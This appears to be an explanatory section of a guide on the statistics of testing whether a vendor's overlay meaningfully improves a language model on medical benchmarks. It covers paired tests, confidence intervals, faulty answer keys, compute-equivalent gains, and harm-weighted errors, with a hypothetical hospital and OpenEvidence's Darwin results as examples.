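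## How large and lasting a gain must be

In the hypothetical hospital experiment, the vendor's parts raised the score from 82% to 86%. That 4-point gain could be due to chance. Even if it is real, it might matter little in practice or disappear when the hospital moves to the next base model.

### Counting the answers that differ

When two systems answer the same questions, most of the answers reveal nothing about which system is better, because both are right or both are wrong. The useful ones are the discordant answers, where only one system is right. Suppose a base model and an assistant built on it both take MedQA's 1,273-question test:

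| | Base model right | Base model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 1,130 | 35 |
| Assistant wrong | 16 | 92 |

The base model scores 90.0% and the assistant 91.5%. The whole gain of 1.5 points comes from the 51 discordant questions, 4% of the test. If the overlay made no real difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

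z = (35 − 16) / √(35 + 16) = 2.7

By convention, a gain is statistically significant if *z* is at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, only 5% of the time. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 35 to 16 about 1% of the time.

To put a margin of error on the gain, let *b* be the share of questions that only the assistant gets right and *c* the share that only the base model gets right. In terms of the fix and break rates, *b* is (1 − *a*)*f* and *c* is *ah*. The gain is *b* − *c*, and with *n* questions its standard error is

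√((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n*)

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gain. If 4% of answers are discordant and the gain is 1.5 points, *b* is 0.0275 and *c* is 0.0125. The last column of this table gives the test's power, the chance that a true gain of this size would produce a significant result.

| Questions | Standard error | *z* | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
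| 500 | 0.89 points | 1.7 | 39% |
| 1,273 | 0.56 points | 2.7 | 77% |
| 1,390 | 0.53 points | 2.8 | 80% |

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which here takes about 1,390 questions. A 500-question test would be more likely to miss this gain than to detect it. Any significant result would also overstate the gain, because a measured gain must exceed about 1.75 points to be significant with 500 questions.

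Someone who has only the two total scores can't count the discordant answers and has to treat the two results as unrelated. In this example, the standard error on 1,273 questions would be about 1.15 points instead of 0.56, and reaching 80% power would take nearly 5,900 questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends that developers publish the paired difference and its standard error with the scores.

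The number of questions needed also depends on how many answers the overlay changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, under assumptions equivalent to about 11% of answers changing in this way. In Buskila's test, retrieval changed 24% of Gemma 3's answers in this way. If an overlay changes that many answers, detecting a 1.5-point gain would take about 8,200 questions.

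A gain that isn't statistically significant may still be real. To show that an overlay adds nothing worth having, the hospital would need a confidence interval that lies entirely within a range of differences it considers unimportant, such as one point either way. It should choose that range before the test.

### Repeated runs, related questions and many tests

*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these statistics, notes that the gap between two runs of one model can be larger than the reported gap between two different models. Some discordant answers in a comparison may therefore have nothing to do with the overlay.

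The hospital can check this by comparing repeated runs of the base model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test, in which the true difference is known to be zero. If 3% of answers change between right and wrong from one run of the base model to the next, and 4% change between the base model and the assistant, then most of that 4% may be ordinary variation.

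Running each system several times and averaging the scores for each question reduces this variation. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest difference that a 198-question test can detect falls from 13.2 points with one run of each system to 7.5 points with ten. Further runs would help little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from which 198 questions are in the test. A tester who counted ten runs of 198 questions as 1,980 separate questions would get far too small a standard error.

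Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to make it always give the same answer. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly, a temperature of zero makes it right every time, and if the chance is 40%, wrong every time. This removes the randomness within each question but increases the differences between questions. The test may be no more precise than before, and the tester can no longer improve its precision by repeating it.

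Related questions cause a similar problem. If five questions concern the same patient's notes, an overlay that misreads the notes may get all five wrong. Suppose the hospital has 500 questions, five about each of 100 patients, and the overlay's effects on questions about the same patient have a correlation of 0.25. The variance of the average gain is then 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2 times as large as for unrelated questions, so the 500 questions measure the gain only as precisely as 250 unrelated ones would.

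The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which treats the patient rather than the question as the independent unit. Miller calculated it for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and got 1.34 points, three times the ordinary standard error of 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test with fewer questions per passage, clustering increased the standard error by only about 10%.

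According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Messing found in 2026 that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the true standard error were twice the reported one, a reported *z* of 2.7 should be about 1.3, which chance could easily explain.

Running many tests also makes a lucky result more likely. If an overlay has no effect and a vendor runs ten independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be significant. The hospital can avoid this by naming one main measure in advance. If it needs all ten tests, it can use Holm's correction, which requires the strongest result to have a p-value below 0.5% (5% divided by ten), the next below 0.56% (5% divided by nine), and so on. The 1.5-point gain on MedQA, with a p-value of about 1%, would fail if it were the strongest of ten results.

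### Ceilings and faulty answer keys

An overlay can add at most 2.6 points to the score of a general model that already gets 97.4% on a sample of MedQA. A gain of 1.5 points would require correcting 58% of the model's errors without introducing any new ones.

Some of those errors may come from flawed test questions. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Google researchers had physicians re-examine MedQA's test questions. The physicians answered each question and noted any missing information, then saw the official answer and reconsidered their own. By this count, 7.4% of the questions were unfit for use because they lacked key information, had a wrong official answer or allowed more than one reasonable answer. That is about 94 questions, almost three times the 33 that a model scoring 97.4% on the full test would miss.

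Models can score above 92.6% because many of the flawed questions still have a guessable answer. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) cites a MedQA question about a 60-year-old man's dermatitis that depends on an image missing from the text-only version. A model might still guess the diagnosis from the rest of the case or remember the answer from its training data. Wrong official answers are harder to excuse than missing information. In MedExQA, another medical test, one question asks which cranial nerve is associated with chewing. The official answer is the ninth, although the correct answer, the fifth, is also among the options.

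Faulty answer keys matter most when scores are near the maximum, because they then make up a larger share of the apparent errors. If the general model's wrong answer matched a faulty key, an overlay that corrected it would lose a point. Training on faulty keys can also teach an assistant wrong answers. A model that Ye and colleagues trained on their corrected MedCalc-Bench answers had a measured accuracy of 71.4%, compared with 62.6% when it was trained on the originals.

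The hospital could have pharmacists recheck every question on which either system disagrees with the answer key, without telling them which system gave which answer. They should also check a sample of the questions on which both systems' answers match the key, because the key could be wrong there too.

#### OpenEvidence Darwin

OpenEvidence announced in September 2026 that its Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, the test had 660 questions. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%.

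On 660 questions, those percentages correspond to two, five and six wrong answers. Darwin made no errors, so it was right on every question where only one of the two models being compared was correct. But if Darwin and Claude Fable 5 were equally good, two such questions would both favour the same model half the time. If Darwin and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally good, all six of theirs would favour the same model about 3% of the time. That result is significant at the 5% level, but not after correction for three comparisons.

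McNemar's test can't give a significant result with five or fewer discordant answers. If the base model misses only two of 660 questions, the test therefore can't detect an improvement, however good the overlay is.

The 660 questions are about half of MedQA's full test set, so it matters how OpenEvidence chose them. If some have a wrong answer in the key, Darwin must have given the same wrong answer to get a perfect score. It might have learned how exam writers think, or it might have seen the questions in training. If OpenEvidence removed the faulty questions first, the perfect score is easier to explain, but it still doesn't show how Darwin compares with a model that missed two.

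OpenEvidence had already claimed a perfect score on a similar test, the US medical licensing exam. Fierce Healthcare's 2025 article *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model* reported the claim, up from 90% two years earlier. When an earlier and a later model both get perfect scores, those scores can't show whether the later one is better.

Harder tests leave more room for differences between models to show. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* reports that Darwin scored 72.8% on MedXpertQA, 82.7% on HealthBench Professional and 87.2% on NOHARM, ahead of the next-best model on each. These results are more informative than the perfect score, but they come from OpenEvidence's own product comparison.

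Even with older models, a harder test could show a wider gap. *MedXpertQA* (2025) reports that o1 led DeepSeek-R1 by 3.6 points on MedQA (96.0% to 92.4%) and by 6.9 points on MedXpertQA's harder text questions (44.7% to 37.8%). New tests also need checking. Before MedXpertQA was released, expert reviewers found and corrected hundreds of faults, including 399 text questions with inapplicable answer options.

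### Points, errors and odds

Suppose an overlay raises accuracy from 90% to 93%. A vendor could describe this gain in several ways:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 93 − 90 | 3 |
| Relative gain in accuracy | 3 / 90 | 3.3% |
| Share of errors removed | 3 / 10 | 30% |
| Odds ratio | (93/7) / (90/10) | 1.48 |

Percentage points are the most useful measure of a gain's practical effect. A gain of 3 points means 30 fewer wrong answers per 1,000 questions. That number would be the same if the base model scored 50%, although the assistant would then have removed only 6% of the errors.

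The share of errors removed is better for comparing gains at different base accuracies, because it accounts for how much room there was to improve. Like the gain in points, though, it is a net figure. It can also make a tiny difference look enormous when base accuracy is close to 100%. For example, Darwin removed 100% of Claude Fable 5's errors on MedQA, but there were only two.

The odds ratio is useful for pooling studies, as in the meta-analysis of medical retrieval, but few people understand it intuitively. It treats right and wrong answers symmetrically, and it is infinite when one system makes no errors.

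### How much training would match the overlay

None of those measures shows how hard it would have been to get the same gain from a better base model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed one that does, the compute-equivalent gain. Compute here means the amount of calculation used to train a model. The method has four steps:

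1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute *C*, without the overlay.
2. Measure its performance with the overlay.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ needed to train a model that performs equally well without the overlay.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

A result of 5 means the overlay improves performance on that test as much as five times the training compute would. In one example, a language model with about 6 billion parameters attempted each maths problem 100 times, and a second model, called a verifier, picked the attempt most likely to be correct. With the verifier, the small model beat a model with 175 billion parameters that didn't use one. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 26.

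When no model of exactly the right size exists, researchers can estimate *C*′ from how scores rise with compute. Davidson and colleagues looked at an improved verifier trained with help from human graders, who checked each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The verifier raised the score by 8 points, while a model with 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher. If multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points, the compute-equivalent gain is 200^(8/20), or about 8.

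Most of the methods studied, which included fine-tuning and overlays, improved performance more than a fivefold increase in compute would, and several improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. Where a method needed extra training, this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But some methods made each answer much more expensive, including the verifier, which raised the cost about 200-fold.

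Davidson and colleagues warn against reading too much into any single figure. They took their numbers from papers by other researchers, who may have chosen tests that favoured their own methods. The results can also vary with the model's size and the task. Toolformer, a small model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a translator, gained the equivalent of more than 20 times the compute on maths questions but nothing on translation.

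A very high compute-equivalent gain may also mean that extra training hardly helps on that test. The trend method gave a gain of 1.2 million for one maths system, and Davidson and colleagues found some of their estimates from this method implausibly high. The measure has no meaning for a test of a hospital's private protocols, because no amount of training on public text would teach a model those protocols.

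Measuring compute-equivalent gain also depends on a good baseline. Davidson and colleagues credit LATS, the coding agent that explores many versions of a program, with a gain of more than 10, because GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt. In Kapoor and colleagues' later comparison, GPT-4 solved fewer problems with LATS than with a simple retry program. The gain would have been smaller if measured against a retry program.

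### How many months a gain is worth

A hospital usually can't find out how much compute went into a commercial model, but it can record how fast successive models improve. If an overlay adds 3 points and the base model improves by 6 points a year, the overlay is worth

3 / 6 = 0.5 years

The plain base model would reach the assistant's current score in about six months. If the hospital needs four months to install the assistant and check that it is safe, it will have the advantage for only two months.

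A model's progress in percentage points has to slow near the ceiling, so the same 3 points might appear to be worth several years on MedQA simply because few errors remain. Comparing error rates avoids some of this problem. If the base model's error rate halves every year, an overlay that removes 30% of errors is worth log(1/0.7) / log 2 = 0.51 years of progress, again about six months.

The hospital should measure the rate of progress on its own private questions, because scores on public ones may rise through contamination. It should use the same harness and run a fresh prompt search for each model. The estimate will still be rough, since a single release may bring more than a year's expected progress or almost none.

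### Moving the overlay to the next model

An estimate in months assumes that the hospital would keep the overlay on its old base model. But the vendor can usually move it to the new one. To find out whether it still helps there, the hospital needs four results on the same questions. These are invented:

| | Without the overlay | With the overlay | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current base model | 80% | 86% | 6 points | 30% |
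| Next base model | 87% | 89% | 2 points | 15% |

The next base model alone beats the current assistant, so keeping the current assistant would be a mistake. But the overlay still adds 2 points to the new model. Someone who compared the new model only with the current assistant might declare the overlay obsolete. A vendor could also claim a gain of 9 points by comparing the new assistant only with the old base model.

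If adding the overlay to the next model changed whether the answer was correct on 6% of 1,000 questions, the confidence interval for the 2-point gain would run from about 0.5 to 3.5 points. The overlay would probably still help, but perhaps too little to justify its price.

The vendor should test the overlay on the new model twice, once unchanged and once after adjusting it. The first result shows what would happen if the base model changed without warning, as it can in a custom GPT. The second shows whether the method can still improve on the base model. The vendor should put the same effort into the new base model's own prompt. It is also worth removing the overlay's parts one at a time again. When the Medprompt team moved to o1-preview, worked examples began to reduce performance instead of improving it. If a vendor kept every part, the harmful ones could hide the gains from the useful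 ones.

The hospital can get some idea of how the gain will change with the next release by testing the overlay on last year's model and the current one, or on a small and a large model from the same family. If the gain shrinks as the base model gets stronger, as Kim, Sohn and colleagues found with retrieval, it will probably shrink further. A steady gain is encouraging, but the next model might include a feature that replaces the overlay.

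### A working definition of a step change

The measures above can be combined to define a step change. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and a tester who prefers different ones should set them before seeing the results.

| Requirement | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Fair baseline | The same base model with its best prompt, its general tools and an equal budget |
| Clear of chance | The 95% confidence interval for the gain excludes zero, on one main measure named in advance |
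| Large | The overlay removes at least a quarter of the base model's errors and is worth at least six months of base-model progress |
| Holds on new tasks | The share of errors removed is at least half as large on new questions from a different source, written after the vendor finished the overlay |
| Lasts | On the next base model, the adjusted overlay removes at least half the share of errors it removed before, and the interval again excludes zero |

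The size threshold is a share of the errors because a fixed number of points would be too easy to reach at a low base accuracy and impossible near 100%. A quarter of the errors is 5 points for a model that scores 80% and 1 point for one that scores 96%. The six-month requirement rules out a gain that the next routine update would probably match. The last two rows allow the effect to halve because an overlay normally loses some of its effect on unfamiliar questions or with a stronger model.

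The hospital's assistant would narrowly miss the size threshold, because it cut errors from 18% to 14%, a 22% reduction. With 500 questions and 10% discordant answers, the confidence interval for its gain would run from 1.3 to 6.7 percentage points, or roughly 7% to 37% of the errors. The hospital could conclude that the overlay helps, but would need a larger test to find out whether it removes a quarter of the errors.

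An overlay that doesn't meet this definition may still be worth buying. A 22% cut in errors could easily justify a modest subscription, and so could getting the same accuracy more cheaply. The definition applies to the stronger claim that the overlay has changed what the model can do.

### When a small gain prevents serious harm

Counting all errors equally can hide changes in the ones that matter most. Suppose that, in 1,000 answers, an overlay fixes four severe errors, such as missed drug interactions, but introduces ten mild ones. Accuracy falls by 0.6 points, but most hospitals would still want the overlay because it reduces total harm. With NOHARM's weights of 24 for a severe error and 1 for a mild one, harm falls by 4 × 24 − 10 = 86 units.

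A small gain can also prevent many errors if people use the assistant often. If a hospital's staff ask it 50,000 questions a year, cutting the rate of severe errors from 1.0% to 0.7% would prevent 150 of them a year. If the hospital waited for the next base model to achieve the same reduction, patients treated in the meantime would not benefit.

For these cases, a looser definition could drop the threshold for total errors and the requirement that the gain last. The overlay would still have to reduce severe errors on new questions by more than chance would explain, without causing new harm that outweighs the benefit. The hospital would repeat the test whenever the base model changed.

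This evidence is harder to collect because severe errors are rare. If exactly one of the two systems, the assistant or the base model, made a severe error on 0.5% of questions, detecting a cut of 0.3 percentage points with 80% power would take about 4,350 questions. The hospital can reduce the work by testing more of the questions where a mistake would be dangerous, then weighting the results by how often staff ask each kind of question. A small test also can't rule out new dangers. If an assistant makes no severe errors in 500 answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

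Not every error in a test would reach a patient. In a caveat to Darwin's results, quoted by TechTarget, OpenEvidence said that the benchmarks test models without a doctor, whereas in practice the tools support a doctor's judgement. A pharmacist might catch an impossible dose whether or not the overlay corrected it, but miss an interaction that neither system mentioned. Before accepting a small gain as a safety improvement, the hospital should have staff make decisions with and without the overlay, and count the severe errors in those decisions.
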